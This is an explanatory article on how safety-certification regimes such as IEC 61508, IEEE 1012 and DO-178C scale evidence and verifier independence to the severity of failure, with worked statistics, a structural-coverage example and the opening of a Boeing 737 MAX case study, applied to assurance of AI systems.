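# Independent Verification and Severity-Scaled Evidence in AI Assurance and Certification

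## Evidence, severity and independence: the basic ideas

Certification regimes for dangerous technology, from aircraft software to industrial shutdown systems, tend to share two rules. The maker must supply more evidence of safety when a failure would do more harm, and someone else must confirm the maker's claims. Both rules predate modern AI, and regulators, standards bodies and AI companies are now working out how far they apply to it.

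A hospital might use the same AI model to draft notes of staff meetings and to recommend drug doses. If the notes give the wrong date for the next meeting, a colleague will probably correct it, and at worst a few people will turn up on the wrong day. A tenfold error in a dose can kill a patient. The model has the same benchmark scores in both jobs, but the hospital would need more evidence for the second. It might reasonably ask for only a few weeks of trial use before letting the model write notes. Before letting the model recommend doses, it would want tests on cases like those of its own patients, an account of what happens when a record is incomplete, and the opinion of someone with no stake in the outcome.

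### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the system failed in a given role. Likelihood is how probable that failure is, and risk combines the two. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, follows Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation, in which an analyst asks what could go wrong, how often it happens and what the consequences are. Analysts often express the risk of each event as its frequency times its consequences.

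A failure can also happen without hurting anyone, because somebody catches it in time. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore splits the expected loss from failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes an error in one of every hundred outputs in both of its jobs. A pharmacist catches nine in ten of the wrong doses, but nobody checks the meeting notes. A dosing error is then much less likely to cause harm than an error in the notes. Even so, one patient in a thousand receives a wrong dose, which is far worse than one muddled set of notes in a hundred.

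Severity is best graded separately from likelihood because a developer's claim that failures will be rare itself needs evidence. If that claim could lower the system's grade, it would also lower the amount of evidence required to support it. Srivastava applies the same reasoning to safeguards. A system's consequence class stays the same even if a control stands between the failure and the patient. A pharmacist's check does not make dosing a low-severity task, and the hospital still has to show that the check works. Srivastava has not tested the method empirically, but the argument about circularity does not depend on that. Industrial engineers are somewhat more lenient. They usually credit other protective measures before deciding how much of the remaining risk an electronic safety system has to remove.

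### Evidence, verification, assurance and certification

Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim about a system is true, such as test results, operating records, an analysis of the design or a mathematical proof. Verification means checking a piece of work against its requirements. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) stated that verification aims to demonstrate, through review, analysis or tests, that the outputs of each phase of a system's life meet the requirements for that phase.

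Engineers pair verification with validation, which checks whether the finished product serves its intended use. The difference matters when the requirements are wrong. If the specification for the dosing system sets the maximum dose too high, the software can follow it perfectly, pass verification and still poison people.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will not fail in specified ways. Certification is a formal decision by a recognised body that a system meets stated requirements. A certificate gives little assurance if the requirements are weak or the body checks them carelessly. There can also be assurance without certification, when a system has been studied well but never certified.

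Under a rule of severity-scaled evidence, greater severity requires more evidence and stronger kinds of evidence. The kind matters as much as the amount because it takes many tests to demonstrate a low failure rate.

### Who does the checking

The usual terms for checkers depend on their role in the transaction. In first-party checking, the maker examines its own product. In second-party checking, the customer or another prospective user examines it, as when the hospital runs its own trials before buying. In third-party checking, the examiner is neither maker nor user, such as a commercial testing body.

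These labels leave a good deal open. A third party might do nothing but reread the maker's own test reports, or it might depend on the maker for next year's contract. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, offers a finer account in its standard 1012 on verification and validation. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) broke independence into three dimensions:

- **Technical independence.** The verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test and analysis tools, or first check any shared tool for errors that could mask errors in the software.
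- **Managerial independence.** The verifiers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they can report findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence.** Someone outside the development organisation controls the verification budget, so that nobody can starve the check by moving its money elsewhere.

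IEEE's definition of financial independence concerns control of the budget, but its stated purpose also includes protection from adverse financial pressure. A verifier whose fee depends on a pass is under such pressure even if it controls its entire budget, so financial independence should also rule out payment by result.

Real arrangements are often independent in one dimension but not another. IEEE described five common ones. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation verifies the system and is independent in all three dimensions. In the "modified" form, the main contractor manages both development and verification, which weakens managerial independence. "Integrated" verifiers have their own managers and budget but work alongside the developers, who get quick feedback, though the verifiers lose some of their fresh viewpoint. "Internal" verification uses the developer's own staff and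 compromises all three dimensions, since colleagues share assumptions and the development group can divert the verification budget. "Embedded" verifiers are weaker still, because they mainly check that developers follow the agreed procedures. According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could cost lives. The current edition, published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), still sets its requirements by integrity level, a grade that reflects how much depends on the system.

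A verifier that is fully independent on all three dimensions can still miss what the developer missed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, cites a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. People who have never met can still make mistakes on the same hard part of a problem. Separating staff, managers and money makes shared mistakes less likely, but how much less is an empirical question.

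### A graded ladder: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. Engineers analyse the hazard, decide how much risk the function must remove, and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level has a reliability target. For a function needed less than once a year, the target is a range for the probability that it fails when needed. Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function that may fail at most one time in 200. If a dangerous pressure rise occurs once a year, the function cuts the rate of accidents from one a year to one in 200 years.

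The level also determines how much work the developers must do and document. In Lundteigen's adaptation of the standard's tables, documentation of each development step is mandatory at every level, but the expected thoroughness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Automated checking of error-prone program code has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4.

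The required independence rises in the same way. Before the hazard is present, someone must carry out a functional safety assessment, a judgement on whether the system is safe enough. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, reproduces the table of assessors from the 2010 edition, which is still in force. The table below shows those assessor requirements alongside the reliability targets that Lundteigen lists.

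| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Who may assess |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | An independent person, preferably an independent department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent department, preferably an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An independent organisation only |

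These rungs apply to the design and construction of the safety system. For the rest of the system's life, including the original hazard analysis and later operation, the 1997 IEC draft based the assessor's minimum independence on the consequences of failure. An independent person was enough where the typical harm was a minor injury. Where one person could die or suffer serious permanent injury, the minimum was either an independent person or an independent department. For several deaths it was an independent department or organisation, and for "very many people killed" it was an independent organisation. The draft only "highly recommended" these minimums, and companies could depart from them if they explained why. The 2010 table that Yokogawa quotes uses the stronger wording "minimum required".

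Where the ladder leaves a choice, IEC listed the factors that favour the more independent assessor: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, novel design or technology, and a lack of standardised features. The list does not give good performance as a reason to choose the less independent assessor.

At the highest level of independence, IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation, but this need not be an outside one. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces IEC's own explanation that a company may use an internal body if that body has the relevant skills and is separate, in management and other resources, from the people responsible for development. A small firm, conversely, may have to hire an outsider even to supply an independent person. Many manufacturers go to a third party anyway, and Lundteigen names TÜV and Exida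 as well-known certifiers. But in IEEE's terms, IEC 61508 requires managerial separation, not third-party checking, even where very many people could die.

The graded independence requirements are also about to expand. The 1997 draft graded the independence required of functional safety assessors, whose work covers every phase of a system's life, but left the independence of everyday verification to industry-specific standards. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds separate minimum-independence tables for verification and validation. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

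IEC 61508 is currently more useful to AI assurance as a model to follow than as a route to approval. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions, and suggests this is because training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly and engineers cannot review the result line by line as they would ordinary code. The draft third edition includes a clarification on AI in its scope. Other industries have their own standards that require more evidence as the severity of failure increases, such as DO-178C for airborne software.

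### How many failure-free trials?

Suppose the hospital tries the dosing system on *n* cases and sees no errors. Let *p* be the failure rate that it wants to rule out. If the true rate were *p*, and each case turned out independently of the others, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a system that bad to have at most a 5% chance of getting through, so it needs

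(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the number of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate below *p* at 95% confidence. For *p* = 0.1 the formula gives 28.4, so the hospital needs 29 trials. For *p* = 0.001 it needs 2,995. When *p* is small, the number is approximately 3/*p*. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below *p*.

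The result depends on some strong assumptions. The trials have to be independent, so 2,995 slight variations on one patient's record would not count as 2,995 trials. They have to come from real use, with each type of case appearing as often as it does in practice. If the test set leaves out children, or patients with failing kidneys, it does not measure the error rate for them. Someone has to recognise a wrong dose when it occurs, and the system has to stay the same, since a new model version or a change in its instructions can invalidate the result. The formula also assumes no failures. If one error turns up and the hospital still wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, it has to plan for roughly 4,740 trials.

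SIL 4 is the highest level on the IEC scale. Its loosest target is fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, and showing by testing alone that a function meets it takes 29,956 failure-free trials. For functions that work continuously, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the same reasoning, a test of this target would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years on a single machine. Nobody can run that test before a product goes on sale. More tests alone would not be enough at the upper levels, so severity-scaled regimes also ask for other kinds of evidence, such as traceable requirements, code analysis and records of how the developers worked.

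### Capability-insensitivity

Capability is what a system can do at its best, as measured by performance tests. A requirement is capability-insensitive if it does not change merely because the system performs better. This means that two systems with the same role, setting and potential harm from failure need the same evidence, confirmed by an equally independent checker, even if their performance scores differ.

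The required number of failure-free trials depends on the failure rate that the hospital wants to rule out and the confidence it wants, not on the system's actual failure rate. A better system is still more likely to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. The chance is 74% at 1 in 10,000 and 97% at 1 in 100,000.

IEC's consequence categories work in a similar way. IEC defined them as the consequences that would arise if the safety system failed when it had to operate, so the assessor assumes the failure and doesn't grade by how reliable the system is. IEEE's 2004 scheme also considers likelihood. It sets integrity levels from the consequence of an error and the likelihood of an operating state that contributes to it. An error with catastrophic consequences gets level 4 if that state is common and level 3 if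 it is infrequent. That likelihood mostly describes the conditions in which the software has to work, which a higher benchmark score does not change.

A high score can reduce the amount of evidence a developer still has to provide, but only if the tests behind it meet the assumptions above. If the hospital already holds 2,000 valid, failure-free dosing cases, it needs only 995 more to reach the required total, which is still 2,995. A top mark in a pharmacology exam would not reduce the number of cases needed, because exam questions are not a sample of the patients on the ward.

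Capability can still raise the requirement indirectly, by changing what people use a system for. A hospital that likes a model's meeting notes may try it on discharge letters, then on drug interactions, and eventually on doses. Each step makes more serious harm possible and therefore requires more evidence. Severity is harder to separate from capability when the capability is itself the source of danger. If a model becomes able to help someone build a weapon, the worst possible outcome of releasing it becomes more severe, even though its official purpose has not changed. This is the best argument for tying requirements to capability, and it is strongest for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list every use in advance.

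## Airborne software: five levels of required evidence

Civil aviation grades software by the worst outcome its failure could cause. The grades are the five design assurance levels of DO-178C, which authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve software for commercial aircraft. Level A software needs the most evidence and level E needs none. RTCA, an American standards body, issues the document jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first edition came out in 1982 and the current one in 2012. Much of the published analysis concerns the 1992 edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C kept most of its text.

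IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each of its safety integrity levels, but DO-178C attaches none to its software levels. In aviation, the rates apply to events on the aircraft, and the link between those rates and the software evidence is the hardest part of the scheme to justify.

### From aircraft hazards to software levels

Engineers set the level before they write the software. They start by asking how the failure of each aircraft function, such as flight control, navigation or fuel management, would affect the aeroplane and everyone aboard. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that failure includes doing the wrong thing or acting at the wrong time, which is often more serious than not working at all.

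Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the top of the wing after touchdown so that the wing stops lifting and the wheels can brake. If they stay down, the aircraft needs more runway to stop, but if they rise in flight, it may hit the ground short of the runway.

The industry guideline ARP 4761 describes this assessment, and ARP 4754A covers the accompanying design work. Designers use the results to remove hazards or make them less severe, perhaps by adding a backup. Every addition needs its own analysis. For example, an automatic extinguisher in the cargo hold reduces the danger from fire, but analysts must then ask how it could fail and what new hazards it brings.

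Eventually the designers reach a component, such as a program, that they no longer break down for safety purposes. They write requirements for it and insist that the developers implement them correctly. The program's level depends on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. The table below lists the classes and rates from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), alongside the matching software levels.

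| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
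| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The FAA also defines the rates in words. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. A hazardous condition may happen a few times across the fleet. The numerical limits are orders of magnitude, so a calculated rate up to three times the limit can still pass in the two most severe classes. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

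Designers must show that a catastrophic condition would occur only at a low rate and that no single failure could cause it. With rare exceptions, they have to assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it looks.

Good performance does not lower a program's level. A version of the spoiler program that has passed every test so far must meet the same level A objectives as one with many known bugs.

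### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British Civil Aviation Authority of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit for all such causes together:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

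Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby gives another derivation, from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in all. Suppose again that there are 100 catastrophic conditions, ten in each of ten systems. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of times a given condition occurs in the life of the fleet is 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹, or 0.01, which is a fair reading of "not expected to happen". But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

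Fleets of recent types have also grown to thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. On the old schedule, 5,000 aircraft would fly almost 500 million hours, and 100 failure conditions, each at the limit, would produce about 50 catastrophes. The real record is far better, so the budget does not predict accidents. The FAA says that the numbers are not its accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed with them and with the rule against single failures have proved acceptably safe in service.

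The same guidance limits the numbers to causes that are "statistically controllable". Engineers can estimate how fast a hydraulic pump wears out from the history of many similar pumps. A programming mistake, by contrast, is in every copy of the program from the first day and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

### Why nobody can test for it

The developers of the spoiler program might still hope to run it for long enough to show that it meets the target. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*). This is the continuous version of the trials formula in the previous section. For λ = 10⁻⁹ and 95% confidence,

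*t* = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines. The 100 aircraft in Lloyd and Tye's example would together fly a third of one per cent of that in their service lives.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the case against testing for such rates in a 1993 paper, and so did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, in the same year. Littlewood and Strigini's version has an unsettling corollary. Take an assessor who begins with no idea of the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally credible, and who then sees *t* hours without a failure. The probability of a further *s* hours without one is

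*t* / (*t* + *s*)

An assessor who knows only that a program has run for 10,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of surviving another 10,000. The chance that it survives the 10⁷ hours a small fleet flies in its lifetime is about 0.1%. Real assessors know more about the programs they assess, but if they are confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a practical amount of testing, nearly all of that confidence came from something other than the testing.

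Engineers also cannot test several separately written programs to modest targets and multiply their failure probabilities, because such programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found.

The FAA reasons that engineers can test everything in a simple system but may be unable even to list all the possible states of a complex one. It therefore accepts "development assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be.

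### What each level requires

DO-178C is the usual way to provide development assurance for airborne software, although the FAA will consider other methods. It sets objectives, and developers choose how to meet them.

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents and code. For the spoilers, a system requirement might be that they never rise in flight. A high-level software requirement specifies which signals must be present before they rise. Low-level requirements give enough detail for a programmer to write the source code, which a compiler turns into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Developers check each link and record the connections, so that a reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement and the requirement behind any line of code.

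Rushby gives the number of objectives in DO-178B. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the totals for DO-178C and the type of structural coverage at each level. Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives needing independence | Most demanding structural coverage |
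|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | 65 | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | 57 | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 28 | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The 2012 edition therefore added five objectives at level A, four at B and five at C, and dropped two at D. Some of the new objectives cover parameter data files, which hold settings that change how a program behaves without changing its code. Another, for level A only, requires developers to verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source code. DO-178B had only implied this requirement.

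The number of objectives added at each level varies widely. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA, worked through what each level adds. At level D, developers have to show that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the low-level requirements or the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives and requires review of both. Level B adds only seven, of which three concern whether engineers can verify the requirements and design, three concern compatibility with the aircraft's computer, and one concerns decision coverage. Level A adds two, the check on untraceable machine code and the strictest form of coverage.

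The number of objectives requiring independence increases most at the top two levels. Level B has 13 more than level C, and level A has 12 more than level B. For example, at level B someone other than the author must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, that the algorithms are accurate, and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

This independence is modest by the standards of IEEE 1012. The checker must not have written the item, and the developers must document the separation, but the checker can work for the same company and have the same boss. The authority provides outside review at set stages of the project, although the FAA delegates much of this work to approved employees of the manufacturers.

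### Structural coverage: a worked example

Suppose the spoilers should rise if the pilot has armed the lever and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. A programmer mistakenly inverts the wheel-spin signal, so the program treats stationary wheels as spinning. The table shows four tests.

| Test | Lever armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should rise | Faulty program raises them |
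|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Statement coverage, the level C measure, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Test 1 reaches both the decision and the instruction to raise the spoilers, so it meets this requirement on its own, and the faulty program passes.

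At level B, decision coverage also requires the tests to make each decision evaluate to both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 do this, and the program passes again.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition, by itself, changes the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the lever, since nothing else differs between them. To do it for wheel spin, the tester has to arm the lever, take the weight off the wheels, and test them both stationary and spinning. Those are tests 3 and 4, and the program fails both. Test 3 corresponds to an aircraft on final approach, with the lever armed and the wheels off the ground and stationary, so the faulty program would raise the spoilers in flight.

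MC/DC is much cheaper than trying everything. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

The rule also has less obvious benefits. As Rushby explains, developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. They can reach full coverage only if the requirements have nearly the same branches as the code, so the rule forces them to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirement leads to. Experience has shown that such code sometimes runs in situations nobody anticipated, even when it looks unreachable.

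This matters when a developer wants to replace MC/DC with another method, such as a mathematical proof. DO-178B allows an alternative method if it meets the intent of the objective, but for most objectives nobody wrote the intent down. A substitute that tests the code just as thoroughly could still miss vague requirements and stray code.

### Why should more correctness mean rarer failure?

The tolerable rate for a catastrophic condition is a hundredth of the rate for a hazardous one. The corresponding step for software, from level B to level A, adds two objectives and 12 independent checks. All this work addresses correctness, or whether the program does what its requirements state. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can justify claiming that failures will be rarer, and says the question has had little attention.

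A correct program always meets its requirements, while the failure rate of an incorrect one depends on how often its faults are triggered. A fault that affects every landing will show up within days, but one that requires two sensors to fail in a particular order may not appear for decades. The number of checks a program has passed does not indicate which kind of fault remains.

Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C implies but never states, keeping to the standard's wording without guessing at its reasons. At level D, the argument has two main steps: the high-level requirements faithfully implement the system requirements, and the executable code faithfully implements the high-level requirements. A supporting argument gives grounds for confidence in these steps, such as adequate planning, version control, and quality assurance. The higher levels mostly extend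 this supporting argument, and everything new at level A concerns confidence.

Neither of the argument's main steps mentions safety, so the argument supports a conclusion about safety only if a separate process has already put everything that safety requires into the system requirements. Developers must also tell the people running that process about any requirements they add during development. If the system requirements are bad, Holloway and Graydon warn, developers may correctly implement something dangerous. Likewise, if analysts assign level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, meeting all 26 objectives will not reveal the mistake, and critical errors are more likely to go undetected.

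The project mostly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives is enough for its level, and often could only assert that meeting the objectives is sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to compile a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on the reasons for them, and they agreed even less on which objectives belonged at which level. Engineers evidently arrived at the levels through experience and negotiation. Nobody derived them from the failure rates, though that does not make them wrong.

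Regulators have since tried to supply some of the reasons. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, set up a joint group on software and airborne electronic hardware in 2019. The SW&AEH Task Force's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) lists 20 criteria that a development process should meet and states why each is necessary. The group distinguished work that directly affects how a product behaves from work that adds confidence, and used a list of five error types to decide what applies at each level. The document was meant mainly to help authorities judge standards from other industries, partly because developers had complained that the existing standards were rigid and burdensome. The criteria do not cover machine learning, and the reasons given for them do not show that level A work makes failure a hundred times rarer than level B work.

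### Possibly perfect software

The most developed answer to the puzzle comes from papers by Bertolino and Strigini (1998) and Littlewood (2000), and Rushby applies it to aircraft. It starts with the idea of perfect software, which never causes a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection requires more than correctness. A fuel management program is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as its requirements specify, but it is perfect only if following those requirements always keeps the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied with fuel.

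No sensible assessor would promise that a program is perfect, but one might estimate the probability that it is. Splitting the chance of failure into two cases gives

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so the first product is zero, which leaves

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Reviews, traceability and analysis lower P(imperfect), the probability that any fault remains. Testing lowers P(failure | imperfect), because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up. If level A work removes faults more reliably than level B work, level A software should fail less often, even though nobody has measured its failure rate.

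Different industries rely on different factors. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) to 1. They typically require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 2,995 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. If they accepted that good development had cut P(imperfect) to one in ten, showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would support the same overall claim, and that would take 299 trials.

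Aviation, by contrast, gives no credit for this kind of testing and in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so P(failure | imperfect) is 1. A target of 10⁻⁹ then requires P(imperfect) to be 10⁻⁹ as well, which means that only one level A program in a billion could contain a dangerous fault. Nobody could check that rate against experience, because nobody will ever certify a billion programs.

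Rushby does not believe it either, and offers more plausible numbers. Software has contributed to several known incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. The overall failure rate of recent aircraft software might therefore be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft very heavily, although DO-178B gives them no credit for it, and this may well bring P(failure | imperfect) below 10⁻³. The remaining factor is then

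P(imperfect) = 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures, level A work leaves a dangerous fault in about one program in 10,000. That would be impressive, but it is far from one in a billion. Rushby acknowledges that the calculation is only a sketch. It also treats failures per hour and failures per demand as interchangeable.

The approach explains why evidence of correctness should count. It is much less convincing as a source of numbers, partly because the probability of perfection is a judgement and assessors have little to calibrate it against. Level A software is plausibly more likely to be perfect than level B software. But if testing is equally effective at both levels, level A software would have to be about 100 times less likely to be imperfect to match the tolerable failure rates, and no published data show that two additional objectives and 12 additional independent checks achieve this.

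An assessor who estimates the two factors separately and multiplies them can also understate the chance of failure. Suppose 99% of projects are sound, with P(imperfect) at 10⁻⁵ and P(failure | imperfect) at 10⁻⁴. The other 1% are poor, with values of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The averages across all projects are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³, and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The true average chance of failure is 10⁻⁵, about 80 times higher, because the poor projects have high values for both factors. A team that misunderstands what its software is for is likely to write both the wrong code and the wrong tests.

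The most serious objection is that DO-178C's objectives mostly compare the software with its written requirements, whereas perfection depends on whether those requirements were right. According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures in incident reports and anecdotal evidence come from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. If the chance of a dangerous mistake were one in 1,000 for the requirements and one in 10,000 for the code, making a mistake in the code 100 times less likely would reduce the total by only 9%. MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements, which may help a little but cannot correct a mistake in the higher-level system requirements.

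Rushby's remedies therefore concentrate on requirements. Engineers could use automated tools to check them against safety properties, as the avionics maker Rockwell Collins has done. They could also add a monitor, a small separate program that watches for violations of a basic safety rule. A spoiler monitor might block any command to raise the spoilers while the aircraft is airborne, which turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function. If the main program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance of a dangerous failure is about one in 10 million. Multiplying the two figures is valid because, given those figures, whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on when the main program fails. This would not hold for two ordinary programs that both sometimes fail. However, a monitor can raise false alarms, and one on landing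 would leave the spoilers down when the pilot needs them.

### How much credit does DO-178 deserve?

When Rushby revised the paper in 2012, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, although the industry had depended on software for decades. Flight-control software later played a central part in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, and warning systems that would be impossible without software have largely ended such accidents.

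Rushby does list close calls, including an Airbus A330 upset off Western Australia in 2008, which seriously injured people on board, and an Airbus A340 incident on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. In 2009 a Boeing 747 taking off from Johannesburg retracted some of its wing slats, which help it fly at low speed, after false signals from the thrust reversers. Some of the underlying flaws were so glaring that Rushby wonders how they got past DO-178B. None of these events destroyed an aircraft, so the estimate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is not directly comparable with the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophes. The estimate still suggests that pilots, backups and luck helped prevent crashes, as well as good code.

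A good record under DO-178 also does not prove that DO-178 produced it. Rushby lists several other possible causes:

- Investigators look into every accident and incident, and their findings feed into later standards and designs.
- Airliners are much alike, and big changes come only every 10 or 20 years, so rules based on experience stay relevant.
- Few companies build aircraft systems. Most have long experience and a strong safety culture, and the big manufacturers have traditionally kept a close watch on their suppliers.

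The FAA's rule against single failures belongs on this list too, since it limits the damage that any one faulty program can do.

These causes are hard to separate because they have nearly always occurred together. Companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders usually learn about a fault only when it causes an incident. Outsourcing may eventually help to separate the causes. By 2012 manufacturers were giving a great deal of software work to firms with no tradition of safety culture, and were supervising them less closely. Software from these firms should be about as safe as before if the objectives are the main reason for its safety, but less safe if culture and supervision matter more. Rushby worried that it might be less safe, but had no figures.

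Umer offers limited evidence that the objectives leave much undetermined. The study compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in the traditional sequence of stages and the other in short, repeated cycles. The second project met all the level A objectives, yet had less than half the defect density of the first and needed 76% less effort per requirement. The study covered only one pair of projects and measured defects during development, not failures in flight. But how a team worked evidently made a large difference that its certification level would not have revealed.

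The 71 objectives are only part of what has kept aircraft safe. The investigations, the slow pace of change and the experienced suppliers have also contributed, so an industry that copied only the objectives should not expect the same safety record.

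## The Boeing 737 MAX: a misjudged hazard and delegated checking

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner first approved in 1967. Within two years of its entry into service, two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board, after a new flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The objectives of DO-178C could have done little to prevent this. Boeing had underrated the danger of an MCAS malfunction, and most of the people who could have challenged that rating worked for Boeing.

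Much of the evidence comes from two inquiries. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities studied the certification documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements are harsher than the technical review's, but it quotes Boeing's emails at length and the two inquiries agree on most of the facts.

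### What MCAS did

To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing decided in 2011 to put larger engines on the existing 737. The aircraft sits low, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres this tended to raise the nose, which increases the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Pilots also felt the control column slacken during a tight high-speed turn that the FAA uses as a test, although the rules require the force to increase smoothly.

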